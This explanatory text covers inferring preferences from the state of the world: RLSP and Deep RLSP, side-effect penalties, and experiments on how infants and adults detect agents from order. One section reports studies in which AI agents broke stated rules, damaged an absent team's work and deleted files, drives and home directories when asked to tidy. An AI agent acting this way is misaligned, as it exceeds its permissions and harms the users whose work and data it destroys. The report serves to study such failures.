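The algorithm also infers that she dislikes batteries. She would leave the room in nearly the same state whether she wanted the train running or the batteries gone, so the algorithm gives some weight to each preference. This is harmless in a room with one battery and one train, but in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, the same weights might lead a robot to throw the spares away.

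### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last room, a vase is far from Alice's shortest route but directly on the robot's. RLSP infers a weight of almost zero on broken vases, because Alice was unlikely to go far out of her way to break this one whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore breaks the vase. With the other two methods, the robot avoids it, because they don't account for Alice's route.

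Shah and colleagues then ran RLSP again without specifying where Alice had started, treating every starting state as equally likely. This time the robot avoided the vase. Alice could have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to her goal runs through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she might have taken care to avoid it.

The calculation is the same as for a room that may never have been used. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that Alice's route led past the vase, and that her preference for keeping it intact is equally likely to be 3 units or zero. If the vase is intact after one trip, the probability that she cares about it rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If the observer knows that she never went near it, the probability stays at 0.50.

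Uncertainty improved the score here, which Shah and colleagues attribute to RLSP considering a wider variety of pasts and no longer overfitting to a few. But the better-informed robot made the better inference, because its information showed that Alice had never needed to avoid the vase. The uncertain robot gave some weight to the possibility that she had avoided it, and this matched the true reward only because the researchers had decided that she cared about vases. It would also have protected an empty cardboard box in the same place.

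The problem is more with how the robot uses the inference. As with the oxygen in the air, it treats a lack of evidence as a sign that people are indifferent. A robot that kept the full posterior could take the slightly longer way around.

The unknown starting point made less difference in the other rooms. In the first room, RLSP inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases, since Alice never went near a vase in many of the additional possible pasts, and the spurious reward it had inferred for carpets almost disappeared. It also inferred a weaker preference for apples, because the basket might already have held one or two at the start. It could rule out three, because the robot found only two. In all the rooms the robot still behaved as Alice wanted. Shah and colleagues conclude that a designer need not choose the prior over starting states very carefully, though they add that this may hold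 only in their grid worlds.

### Too short or too long a past

Shah and colleagues also tested RLSP with the wrong horizon. They left the starting state uncertain because, with a known start, Alice often could not have reached s_0 in the assumed number of steps.

The robot did worse when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two actions could have served many different goals, so even an observer who knew the actions would learn little from them.

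Setting the horizon too long did not harm RLSP's inferences about what to avoid, such as breaking the vase. But in the apple room it made Alice seem uninterested in apples, because she had picked only two in that time, and the robot did worse.

The robot's performance also dropped in the battery room. The room's details imply that Alice inserted the battery two time steps before the robot arrived. If she had been there for a hundred steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do it, and hardly any reward function would make that likely.

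Shah and colleagues report that, even with a wrong horizon, a robot using RLSP never did worse than it would have with the specified reward alone. The apple room is a weak test of this because Alice asks for nothing there, so there is little performance to lose. If she had asked for apples, a mistaken inference that she disliked picking them would have counted against her request.

### Does the robot need a theory of what people want?

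The far-away vase example is a good argument for the penalties. Turner and colleagues argue that a robot that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the right one, even if it knows nothing about that goal. If the designer later corrects a mistaken instruction, the vase is still there. The designer also does not have to model Alice or list the features she might care about.

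In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues criticize RLSP for relying on features. They also expect it to interfere in changing environments, as the robot does when it removes the sushi, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. The toy train is evidence against this in the simplest case, since RLSP ignored a change that its model predicted would happen anyway. But the objection seems right about changes that other people make. For example, a robot that has inferred that people like having apples in the basket has a reason to stop a hungry child from taking one.

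Shah and colleagues reply that the penalties also block changes people want. Krakovna and colleagues had considered this problem, using the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They answer that the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works when the request covers the change, as in the easy battery room. In the hard one, the request didn't mention the train, so no reward outweighed the penalty for using the battery. How much this matters depends on how often people fail to mention what they want done, as well as what they want left alone.

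Even for damage, the size of a change is a poor guide to how bad it is. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A large enough penalty shuts the plant down, and a smaller one still favors the toxic reaction. They conclude that such penalties still need to account for which effects are good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. That would improve the penalty but lose some of the advantage of not having to know what people want.

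Doing nothing is not always a safe standard either, since a robot driving a car on a highway would crash if it did nothing. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the robot gets something done. Lindner and colleagues object that this can take the robot straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

Researchers still build on these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing, as Turner and colleagues did, but counts only the losses. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes extending the idea from one agent's options to a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents. It notes that shutting everything down would satisfy any limit on risk but fail any requirement to provide a service,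 which is the same problem as with the chemical plant.

Recent work on agents built on language models often penalizes specific harms instead of change in general. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for its result and penalizes it for breaking stated rules. In the paper's artificial tasks, agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every episode, and adding the penalty brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. This works when someone can write the rules down, but in the vase problem nobody thought to write a rule against breaking the vase.

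A penalty can also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favors for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the harm rate among risky requests from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Giving the agents an automatic check that identified which piece of their code had broken something lowered the harm rate to 20.7% and raised the share of favors granted to 87%. However, the check works only after something breaks, so it is of little use against irreversible damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 39% of users' reports of damage by AI agents involved deletion, including of entire drives and home directories.

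*VeriHarm-Bench* uses what a user would reasonably expect to decide which changes count as harm. Deleting temporary files that the task created may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files in the same folder is not. Both deletions could involve the same amount of change, so a penalty based only on that amount cannot distinguish them.

Requests to tidy up are especially risky, because the agent has to change things and is seldom told what to keep. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorted the changes in wording that led computer-using agents to do damage. In 22.9% of them, the request stressed a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and the agents responded with destructive deletions and resets. A strong penalty on change would prevent much of this damage, but it would also stop the agent from tidying.

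## Simulation: moving bodies and learned models

RLSP has to go through every state of a room, which works on a small grid but not for anything with joints. For example, the state of the "cheetah", a flat two-legged figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo, consists of 17 numbers for the positions and speeds of its parts. Rounding each number to one of ten values would still leave 10^17 states. Deep RLSP, which Lindner and Shah describe, samples a few likely pasts instead of listing them all. It also learns much of what RLSP's designers had to supply by hand, including the features.

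### How Deep RLSP simulates the past

The algorithm first needs experience of the environment. A simulated body moves at random, with no person involved, and the computer records each state, the action taken and the state that followed.

Deep RLSP trains two models on this record. One is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the state from the list. These numbers become the features, and the reward is again a weighted sum of them. The other model, the *inverse dynamics*, takes a state and the action that led to it and predicts the previous state.

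The algorithm then repeats a loop:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current weights.
2. Run this policy, and train an *inverse policy* on the results. Given a state, the inverse policy predicts the action that led to it.
3. Start at s_0 and go backward for T steps. At each step the inverse policy supplies the last action and the inverse dynamics supply the state before it.
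4. From the state where this ends, run the ordinary policy forward for T steps.
5. Add up the features along each path and change the weights in proportion to the difference.

change in θ ∝ Σ f(s) along backward paths − Σ f(s) along forward paths

Both sums are averages over several simulated paths. If a feature is larger in the reconstructed past than in the current policy's behavior, its weight increases, and the next policy will produce more of it.

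This rule comes from RLSP's exact gradient. For a single past, that gradient is the sum over time steps of f(s_t) + (average of F_{t+1}(s′)) − F_t(s_t), where F_t(s) is the expected feature total from state s onward and the average is over possible next states s′. If each action has only one possible result, the average is F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), which the next time step subtracts. The sum then reduces to the feature total along the past minus F at the state where the past began. The forward runs in step 4 estimate F at that starting state.

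The cancellation fails when outcomes are random. Suppose Alice has only one way across the room, and taking it has a 50% chance of knocking over the vase. Finding the vase intact then reveals nothing about her wishes, so the exact gradient is zero. But the backward path contains no broken vase and the forward paths contain 0.5 broken vases on average, so the simplified rule gives −0.5, which wrongly implies that she dislikes broken vases. The simplification does no harm with the MuJoCo bodies, which respond to each action in only one way, but it could in a house, where the same action can have different results.

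Learning the features also changes what the algorithm assumes. Shah had been unsure whether a good list of features is more like a fact about the world or a statement of values, and hoped to find out by learning features without labels. An autoencoder keeps the information needed to rebuild a state, which for a cheetah includes the posture and speed that matter for most tasks. But in a picture of Alice's room, a crack in the vase changes only a few pixels, while a drawn curtain changes thousands. A compressed description could easily keep the curtain and omit the crack, in which case no choice of feature weights could protect the vase.

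### Why the two directions differ

Although the inverse policy learns from the same policy that produces the forward paths, the two sums differ because every backward path has to end in s_0, while a forward path can end anywhere.

The simplest example is an Alice with no preferences, who takes the safe route half the time on a single trip across the room. A well-trained inverse policy, run backward from an intact vase, always selects the safe route, because the other route would have broken the vase. When her policy is run forward from her starting point, the vase breaks half the time. The difference, backward minus forward, is −0.5 broken vases, which matches the exact gradient for the same trip.

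If a cheetah is standing on its front leg in s_0, the backward paths show its hindquarters raised, but under an untrained policy started from the same point, it soon falls over. This difference shifts the reward weights toward staying up. As the policy improves, its forward paths become more like the backward paths, and the weights stop changing when the two match.

This works only if the reconstructed past is plausible. Early in training, the policy has rarely been near s_0, so the inverse policy has little data from which to learn how anyone gets there. Errors also accumulate. If each backward step had a 90% chance of being plausible, a 10-step path would be plausible throughout 35% of the time, and a 20-step path 12% of the time.

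Deep RLSP therefore starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it during training. With T = 1, the policy only has to learn how to behave in states right next to s_0. Running that policy produces data from around s_0 that improves the inverse policy, which can then go back a little further.

Increasing the horizon T during training also changes what T represents. In the grid worlds, T was an assumption about how long Alice had lived in the room. In Deep RLSP, it is the number of steps over which the learned models can still be trusted, which may not cover the period in which she arranged anything.

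### What the missing start state leaves out

RLSP multiplies the probability of each past by the probability that Alice started in that past's first state. Deep RLSP omits this factor. Its backward simulation stops after T steps and uses whatever state it has reached as the starting state.

Working without a known starting state is convenient because an observer rarely knows how a place first looked, but it discards some of the best evidence about what the arranger changed. In the apple room, RLSP could infer that Alice wanted apples picked because it knew the basket had been empty. An observer without that knowledge can suppose that the two apples were always there and Alice just stood around. An indifferent policy run forward from that past also stands around, so the two sums agree and the observer learns nothing.

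The yellow wall in Alice's living room is a similar case. It is good evidence of her taste only if the observer knows that the wall was another color when she moved in, and Deep RLSP has no input for that fact. Inverse models trained on nearly any data from ordinary days would rarely predict that anyone paints a wall, so the wall would be yellow throughout the simulated past.

A body in motion hardly needs this information. Where the cheetah started has little bearing on whether it now wants to run.

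### Running, hopping and balancing from one state

To test the method, the researchers first trained a program on a known reward, such as one for running forward. They took a single state from its behavior and used Deep RLSP to infer what the program had been doing. They scored the resulting policy by the true reward it earned.

They compared Deep RLSP with two methods that do not simulate the past. AverageFeatures rewards the robot for being in states whose features resemble those of s_0. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy alongside a second network that classifies behavior as the policy's or the expert's, and rewards the policy when its behavior is classified as the expert's. In the table, each score for the three methods is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The number in brackets is the standard error, which measures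 the uncertainty in that average.

| Task, given one state | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |

The pendulum is a pole hinged to a cart, and the score is the number of time steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 1,000. Deep RLSP seems far better than AverageFeatures here, but its standard error is nearly as large as its average. With three runs and no negative scores, this can happen only if one run earned almost all of the total score, as with one run near 900 and two near zero. Deep RLSP therefore learned to balance the pole in one of its three runs, while GAIL learned it every time.

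Deep RLSP also had some help in the pendulum test, where the researchers used data from an expert policy to train the features. They did this because a pole on a randomly moving cart falls almost at once, so random data contain few balanced poles. The equivalent in a home would be to learn the features from rooms that people already like.

Simulating the past showed no benefit with the cheetah. For running forward, the scores of Deep RLSP, which simulates the past, and AverageFeatures, which does not, are too uncertain to rank. For running backward, AverageFeatures reached 93% of the fully trained program's score, and Deep RLSP reached 43%.

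The likely explanation is that MuJoCo states include velocities as well as positions, which, as Lindner and Shah point out, makes the task easier than it sounds. A cheetah running backward has a large backward velocity in s_0, so any robot that tries to stay in similar states has to run backward, even if it infers nothing about how the cheetah came to be moving. Deep RLSP had to infer the same behavior using an inverse policy and inverse dynamics, both imperfect, and lost a good deal of accuracy as a result.

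The Deep RLSP paper reports that the method also learned to move a one-legged hopper forward, and describes the results as working "reasonably well". That description is fair for a method that starts with one state and no reward. But the running tests cannot show that simulating the past made the method work, since a method that skipped this step did at least as well.

### Skills that no one wrote a reward for

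The more interesting tests used behavior that is hard to describe in a formula. An algorithm called DADS had produced a set of cheetah movements without any reward, and the researchers picked two of them, balancing on the front leg and jumping. They again gave Deep RLSP only one or a few states.

There is no true reward for balancing, so Lindner and Shah judged the results by watching videos. In the video of balancing learned from one state, they note that the cheetah has learned the broad outline but is not especially good at balancing, and its head sometimes touches the ground. For both skills, the imitation looked closer to the original when the algorithm simulated the past than when it only sought states resembling s_0.

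The reason is not obvious, but one possible explanation is that Deep RLSP also rewards the states that led up to the observed one. A robot that AverageFeatures rewards for looking like a cheetah in mid-air has a reason to crouch and push off, since it cannot stay in the air. But it earns nothing for the crouch itself, and it may find another way to produce similar features, such as flinging itself over. Under Deep RLSP, the crouch is part of what the robot tries to reproduce, which would explain an advantage on skills that pass through several postures. Running also cycles through postures, but its score depends mostly on speed.

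Without a score, we can't tell how large the advantage was. The algorithm also simulated only a short past. For the balancing skill, it simulated at most about ten steps, or half a second of the cheetah's movement, which is much less time than Alice would need to cross her living room.

### When the past has to be simulated

AverageFeatures would do badly in Alice's house because it would assign reward to the dust on the vase as well as to the vase. The grid-world robot that broke the toy train to keep it in place had the same fault.

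Everything in the cheetah's state comes from its own movements, which were produced by a program with a single purpose, and nothing builds up on its own as dust does in a room. The tests therefore leave out the problem that simulating the past is supposed to solve, which is separating what someone did from what would have happened anyway. The success of AverageFeatures is a reason not to simulate the past of a running cheetah, but it is very little evidence about whether to simulate the past of a room.

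Another shortcut is to look for repetition across many rooms. A robot that saw dozens of intact vases in a house and no broken ones would guess that vases should stay intact, without needing a model of how they break. Shah objects that the same reasoning might lead a robot to stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs do not have one.

Suppose 3 out of 100 cliffs have a sign. An observer who assumes every arrangement is equally easy to produce and applies the Boltzmann rule will infer that people dislike signs by ln(97/3), or about 3.5 units. But leaving a cliff bare takes no effort, while a sign has to be made, carried and put up. If that takes 5 units of effort, the same 3% is consistent with people valuing a sign at 1.5 units. A robot would remove the signs under the first estimate but leave them up under the second.

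Knowing that signs on cliffs are put there by people is not quite enough, though. If the effort were only 3 units, the estimate would be −0.5, and the robot would again be on the wrong side. The observer also has to know which cliffs people walk near, because a bare cliff on an uninhabited island, like a vase that Alice never passed, is not evidence of anyone's preferences.

The answer depends on whether resemblance to s_0 describes the arranger's goal well. It does for a cheetah at full speed, and probably for a shelf that Alice straightened a minute ago. It doesn't when the surroundings change by themselves or when the arranger was halfway through a task, as with the packed boxes. In those cases an observer has to work out how the state came about. The cheetah results also show that using a poorly reconstructed past can be worse than not reconstructing it at all.

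### From a cheetah to a household

The arranger in all these tests was a computer program that did not get tired or change its goals, and nobody else was in the simulation. These conditions are favorable, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the method would handle Bob's deadlines.

The robot also had the same body as the agent whose preferences it was inferring. Lindner and Shah say that the inferred policy could serve directly as the robot's policy only for this reason, and that this would not be the case in a realistic application. If Alice arranged a room with two hands, a robot on wheels cannot copy her movements. It needs a reward that describes the room independently of her body, and a score for how a cheetah moves does not measure whether the algorithm found such a reward.

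Deep RLSP did not have to learn the forward dynamics, because it could use the simulator. A household robot would have to learn both the forward and inverse dynamics, and random practice would be a poor way to do it because the robot could break the owner's vases.

Lindner and Shah think the method mainly needs good inverse models and good features, and that their simple way of learning them is unlikely to be enough for much bigger environments or real robots. They expected help from advances in model-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns to predict its environment. They also called the method very promising for learning safety constraints such as "don't break the vase". The tests they describe are of imitation, so the evidence for learning safety constraints comes mainly from the grid worlds.

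### What came after

Few researchers have built directly on Deep RLSP. Later work has mostly developed one of its parts and usually assumes that someone supplies the goal.

*Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) uses a method very similar to Deep RLSP's. It trains a model on random movements to predict the previous state, runs the model backward from a goal, shortens the resulting paths with a search for the quickest route, and trains a policy to imitate them. Each path reaches the goal when played forward because it was generated backward from there. But the goal is given, so the method doesn't infer a preference. *Looking Backward* (2024), a paper on a related technique, notes that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backward model, a weakness Deep RLSP shares, and had been evaluated only in fairly simple mazes.

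Other researchers have used one or more states to specify a task without reasoning about the past. In *example-based control*, a person shows the robot some states in which a task is complete, and the robot learns to reach states like them. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) defines the aim as maximizing the probability of success at some future time. With only one example, this is the same as learning to reach a given state. The method is similar to AverageFeatures but more principled, because it values a crouch for leading to a jump even though the crouch does not look like a jump.

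The drawback is that the robot must discover how to reach the end state. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) notes that a picture of a loaded dishwasher contains no information about the long sequence of actions needed to load it. It therefore also gives the robot examples for simpler auxiliary tasks, so that the robot explores in useful directions. In its experiments, the robot needed less practice with this method than when learning from full recordings.

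A person who picks out examples of success has already judged that they show what she wants. She shows the robot a loaded dishwasher because it is loaded, and would not choose a picture with a broken plate in it. Nobody has selected Alice's living room as an example of success, so a robot that walks into it and uses this method has to infer which parts of the room reflect what she wants.

The closest relative of Deep RLSP comes from cognitive science. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, wanted to model how people guess what someone is doing from a still picture. Their observer sees an agent in state x, partway to an unknown goal, and adds up all the paths that pass through x:

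p(x | goal) = Σ p(start) × p(path | goal) / length of path

Dividing by the path's length reflects the assumption that the picture was equally likely to show any moment of the journey. A given state has a 1 in 4 chance of being the one pictured if the path has 4 steps, and a 1 in 20 chance if it has 20.

An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed x. Even on a grid of 49 squares, it used more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal. Chandra and colleagues adapted a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backward from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach it. Their algorithm starts at x and works backward, choosing likelier previous states more often and correcting for that choice in the sum. At each step, it decides at random whether to stop. If the chance of stopping is 10%, the weight of a path that continues is multiplied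 by 1/0.9, which keeps the estimate correct on average without limiting the length of the past.

Ten samples per goal were enough to give similar inferences in the simpler settings. In a harder one, a fire alarm interrupts an agent spelling a word with letter blocks, and the observer has to guess the word from the blocks left behind. With ten samples, the average error was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the answer from many samples) to 1 (no agreement). The older method's error with ten samples was 0.99, because it almost never found a matching path.

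This algorithm fixes two of its predecessors' weaknesses. It has no fixed horizon, whereas Chandra and colleagues found that RLSP was highly sensitive to its horizon. It restores the belief about starting states, which Deep RLSP dropped. If the observer knows that the agent came from a red house, the algorithm can also simulate some paths forward from red houses and join them to the backward ones.

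The researchers also tried a still picture of a pole on a cart, which doesn't show speeds as the MuJoCo states given to Deep RLSP did. The observer knows that a controller is trying to keep the pole up and has to infer how fast the pole and cart are moving. The researchers trained a neural network to run the physics backward, since exact reversal is difficult and often has no single answer. When the pole had almost fallen, the algorithm inferred that it was falling fast and that the cart was moving quickly left to catch it.

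Deep RLSP's task is the reverse of inferring speed from a known purpose. When the purpose is unknown, Chandra and colleagues' algorithm goes through a list of possible goals one at a time, and in most of their settings each goal is a single thing to reach, such as a gem. Alice's care for her vase shows only in how she moved on her way to other places, so to represent it the list would need every errand she might have run, both with and without care for the vase.

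## Experiments with people: deciding whether someone was there

RLSP assumes that someone used the room, but a visitor to an unfamiliar house has to work out from its state whether anyone was there. In *Traces of Our Past*, a review of the psychology, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) put this task first because people have to notice that someone was there before they can infer what that person did or wanted.

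Bayes's rule shows what the judgment requires.

P(someone | scene) / P(nobody | scene) = [P(scene | someone) / P(scene | nobody)] × [P(someone) / P(nobody)]

An observer needs some idea of what nature does on its own to estimate how likely the scene would be if nobody had been there. Estimating how likely it would be if someone had been there requires knowing what people can do and what mistakes they make. Experiments suggest that people use all three kinds of knowledge and have some of it before they can talk.

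### Order made by a hand, a ball or the wind

*Early understandings of the link between agents and order* (Newman, Keil and colleagues, 2010) tested whether young children expect that wind can scatter objects but is unlikely to sort them. According to Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children*, the first participants were four to six years old. They heard about a boy who left his room, and then either that wind blew in through an open window or that his older sister came in and moved his things. The children then picked the pile of objects that looked most as if the wind, or the sister, had changed it. Scientific American's *"Natural Theologians" Are God's Psychoanalysts* reports that children who had heard about the wind chose only the disordered pile, while those who had heard about the sister were equally likely to choose the disordered pile or the ordered one.

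The children could not say why they answered as they did. Newman told Yale Scientific that their explanations were circular and mostly described the piles they were looking at. So Newman and colleagues turned to 12-month-olds, who are too young to explain their answers, and measured how long they looked at an event, since infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. A curtain hid some blocks while either a plain rolling ball or a ball with eyes put them in order or knocked them into disorder. The infants looked longer when the plain ball had produced order than when it had produced disorder, but they looked about equally long at both results for the ball with eyes. Later trials compared a human hand with a robotic one, and the infants reacted to the robotic hand as they had to the plain ball.

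Newman and colleagues summarize this as a link between agents and order, but the looking times show that infants and preschoolers expect objects to make only a mess and agents to make either a mess or order. These expectations are well suited to detecting whether a person was there. Suppose the sister leaves a pile neat half the time, the wind does so once in a thousand times, and each is equally likely to have been in the room. A neat pile raises the probability that it was the sister from 0.5 to 0.998. A messy one lowers it only to 0.33, so Bob's untidy room is poor evidence that nobody lives there.

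The reaction of twelve-month-olds to the robotic hand shows that these expectations can be wrong, because a machine can stack blocks and infants that age have had little reason to know it.

### A thrower behind the wall

Adults who see a tennis ball fly over a garden fence infer that someone is on the other side. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) tested whether infants make the same inference. Forty 12-month-olds each played with a red beanbag first, so that they would know it did not move by itself. They then watched it fly over a low wall onto a small stage until they lost interest or had seen ten throws. The thrower wore a black glove and stayed out of sight.

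On the test trials, the beanbag landed as before, and then 20 of the 40 infants saw a human hand come onto the stage. They looked at it for an average of 8.1 seconds when it came from the side opposite the beanbag and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Sixteen of the 20 looked longer when the hand came from the opposite side. The other 20 infants saw a toy train instead, and looked for about the same time whichever side it came from (7.7 and 7.6 seconds). The infants seem to have expected a person, not just any object, where the beanbag had started.

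If infants inferred a thrower because beanbags cannot throw themselves, they should not infer one for something that can jump. In a second experiment, 16 infants watched a furry puppet jump about on its own and then fly over the wall. They looked at the hand for 14.5 seconds when it came from the puppet's side and 12.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast with the beanbag group is less secure than the main result because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences only in the direction the researchers predicted.

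Ten-month-olds also looked longer at a hand on the opposite side (10.5 seconds against 8.4). The result was the same whether they had handled the beanbag beforehand or had only seen it lying still, so they had not simply learned to associate hands with beanbags during the session. Some knowledge about hands appears earlier. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing who dunnit*, describe a 1984 study by Leslie in which 7-month-olds grew used to a film of a hand picking up a doll. They became interested again when the film changed whether the hand touched the doll.

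These infants saw a beanbag move, which something must have caused. An intact vase needs no such explanation, so a visitor would have to infer from something else, such as a neat stack of books, that Alice had been there.

### The musical staircase

Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, ran an experiment with adults to separate two explanations of why infants connect order with people. Infants may make the connection only because they have watched adults stack toys and fold laundry, in which case anything orderly should make them think of an agent, whatever else they know about it. Or they may reason about causes, and infer an agent because nothing else they know of could have produced the order.

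They relied on *explaining away*, in which learning of one sufficient cause makes the other possible causes less probable. For example, a wet lawn suggests rain, but rain becomes less probable once someone notices the sprinkler. If people reason about causes, learning of a physical process that would produce the order without an agent should weaken their belief that an agent was involved. If they merely associate order with agents, their belief should not change, because the order looks or sounds the same as before.

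The experiment used a cartoon staircase with five bars that each played a note when struck. On one staircase the notes ran from high to low, so a ball rolling down would play a descending scale. On the other the bars were in a jumbled order, so a rolling ball would play the notes in that order. The participants watched a mallet play the bars, and learned that either a billiard ball or Fred, a cartoon character who could move by himself, would come out of a pipe at the top. A curtain then covered the scene, five notes sounded, and the participants rated what had made them, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred). Sixty adults judged three sequences on each staircase.

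| Notes heard | Staircase with notes in descending order | Staircase with jumbled notes |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The top row shows the main result, that people who heard the same five notes thought of Fred when a ball could not have played them and of the ball when it could. The middle row is just as hard to explain with the association account, because people took a disorderly sound on the orderly staircase as the sign of an agent. The ascending scale, which a ball could not play on either staircase, scored about the same on both.

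Order did not appear to make people more likely to infer an agent, beyond their reasoning about what could have produced the notes. A separate group of 40 adults had rated both scales as more orderly than the scrambled notes. A ball on the descending staircase could produce neither the ascending scale nor the scrambled notes, so if order itself suggested an agent, the ascending scale should have scored higher there. It scored somewhat lower, though the difference could be chance.

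The ratings are also stronger for Fred than for the ball, which makes sense. An ascending scale rules out a ball rolling downhill, but nothing participants could hear rules out Fred, because he can play anything, including what a ball would play. If Fred would choose the descending scale one time in ten, hearing it on the descending staircase lowers the probability that he was there from 0.50 to 0.09.

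According to the notes printed in the paper, a ball rolling down the jumbled staircase would play 5-2-4-3-1, but the scrambled test sequence was 1-3-4-2-5, the same notes in reverse. If this is not a misprint, some listeners may have assumed the ball had produced any scrambled sequence they heard when the stairs were jumbled, without following the individual notes. The result for the descending scale would hold either way.

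The experiment made the reasoning about as easy as possible. Schachner and Kim gave people two possible causes, showed them how the staircase worked, and excluded 24 people who could not remember which steps played the highest and lowest notes. They call it an open question whether people reason the same way when the cause is more uncertain, as it usually is in a house. Still, the infants who watched the puppet did something similar. They did not need to infer a hidden hand, because a puppet that can jump could have gone over the wall by itself.

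### Simulating what nature would do

If people reason this way about rooms, they need a way to judge what would have happened with nobody there. *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) presents a computer model of how they might do this. The model uses a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects fall and collide, to estimate how likely a scene is to arise naturally. The less likely that is, as with a stack of rocks in the woods, the more strongly the model infers an agent. The researchers compared the model with people's judgments and found that people respond to the physical process behind a scene as well as to how it looks.

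An arrangement is evidence that someone was there only if a person would be more likely than nature to produce it, so being unlikely in nature is not enough. Any exact scatter of fallen leaves is very improbable, but nobody infers that someone arranged it, because a person would be no more likely than the wind to produce that particular scatter. A deck of cards in perfect order is as improbable under random shuffling as any other order, but it points to a person because people sort cards and have reasons to do so.

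Archaeologists make the same comparison. In 2008 they found a vulture's wing bone in a German cave, with a V-shaped notch at one end and evenly rounded holes along it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner recount that a replica produced recognizable notes when someone blew through it and covered different holes, which suggested that the bone was a 40,000-year-old flute. Such even holes were unlikely to have a natural cause, and a person would have had a reason to make them, because they allowed the bone to play different notes.

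### Small mistakes as a sign of a human hand

Order helps to distinguish the effects of people from those of wind, but not from those of machines. Small flaws are more useful for that, because people's hands slip and their attention wanders, so the things they make are seldom perfect.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe visual search experiments from 2021 by Michael Lopez-Brau, Clara Colombatto and others. Participants searching for particular towers of blocks found those with small, human-like errors faster and more accurately than perfectly aligned ones. The review also cites evidence that people tend to judge overly perfect objects to be factory-made.

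A crooked tower can therefore be better evidence of a person than a straight one. Suppose a person who stacks ten blocks leaves at least one visibly out of line 95% of the time, while a machine does so 2% of the time. If a person and a machine are equally likely to have built the tower, the probability that a person built it is 98% if it is crooked and 5% if it is straight. In a home where people build 99 towers for every one that a machine builds, even a straight tower is 83% likely to be a person's. Wind is a very unlikely explanation for either tower, because it does not stack blocks.

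The search results are narrower evidence than the staircase ratings because they show that crooked towers catch people's attention, not that people make a considered judgment that someone built them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner accept that such fast detection may involve only low-level attention, but they think that people also reason about errors and that both processes contribute.

People can sometimes also tell whether a trace was left by a human or another kind of agent. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten abstract paintings by students and ten by chimpanzees, and asked which kind of artist had made each one. According to Leiden University, the participants did better than chance, even after the researchers had evened out the colors and textures. The distinction matters in a house with a cat, because paw prints on a counter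 show that an agent was there but are not evidence of what Alice wants.

### Agents that were never there

People also see agents where there are none. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention a theory, which goes back to Justin Barrett's work on religion, that humans have an innately "hyperactive" tendency to detect agents from order. On this view, people attribute what they cannot otherwise explain to an agent, and they suppose a supernatural one if no visible agent could be responsible.

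Schachner and Kim offer an explanation that does not assume an overactive detector. Someone who reasons correctly about causes, but does not know that a physical process could have produced the order, will conclude that an agent did. A person who does not understand natural selection has no good alternative to the idea that somebody designed the eye. Learning about the process should remove the impression of design, as it did for the descending scale.

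Evolution is a harder case than the staircase. Other researchers have proposed that people learn to associate order with agents, because order in nature seems to prompt creationist beliefs even in people who have studied evolution. Schachner and Kim can reply that those people don't fully understand evolution, but this is difficult to test, since continuing to see design could count as a failure to understand. The staircase example shows that explaining away can stop people from inferring an agent when the mechanism is simple and fresh in their minds. It doesn't rule out a learned association that persists in other cases.

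Neither account shows that the impression is correct. Scientific American wrote that the infant experiments had "clear implications" for creationism, but Newman warned in Yale Scientific that they neither support nor disprove intelligent design. The experiments concern why people believe in a designer, not whether one exists. Natural processes can also produce order. In parts of the Arctic, repeated freezing and thawing sorts stones into neat rings, which a hiker unaware of the process could reasonably mistake for campsites. A robot that assumed, as people do, that order is a sign of someone's presence would make the same mistake.

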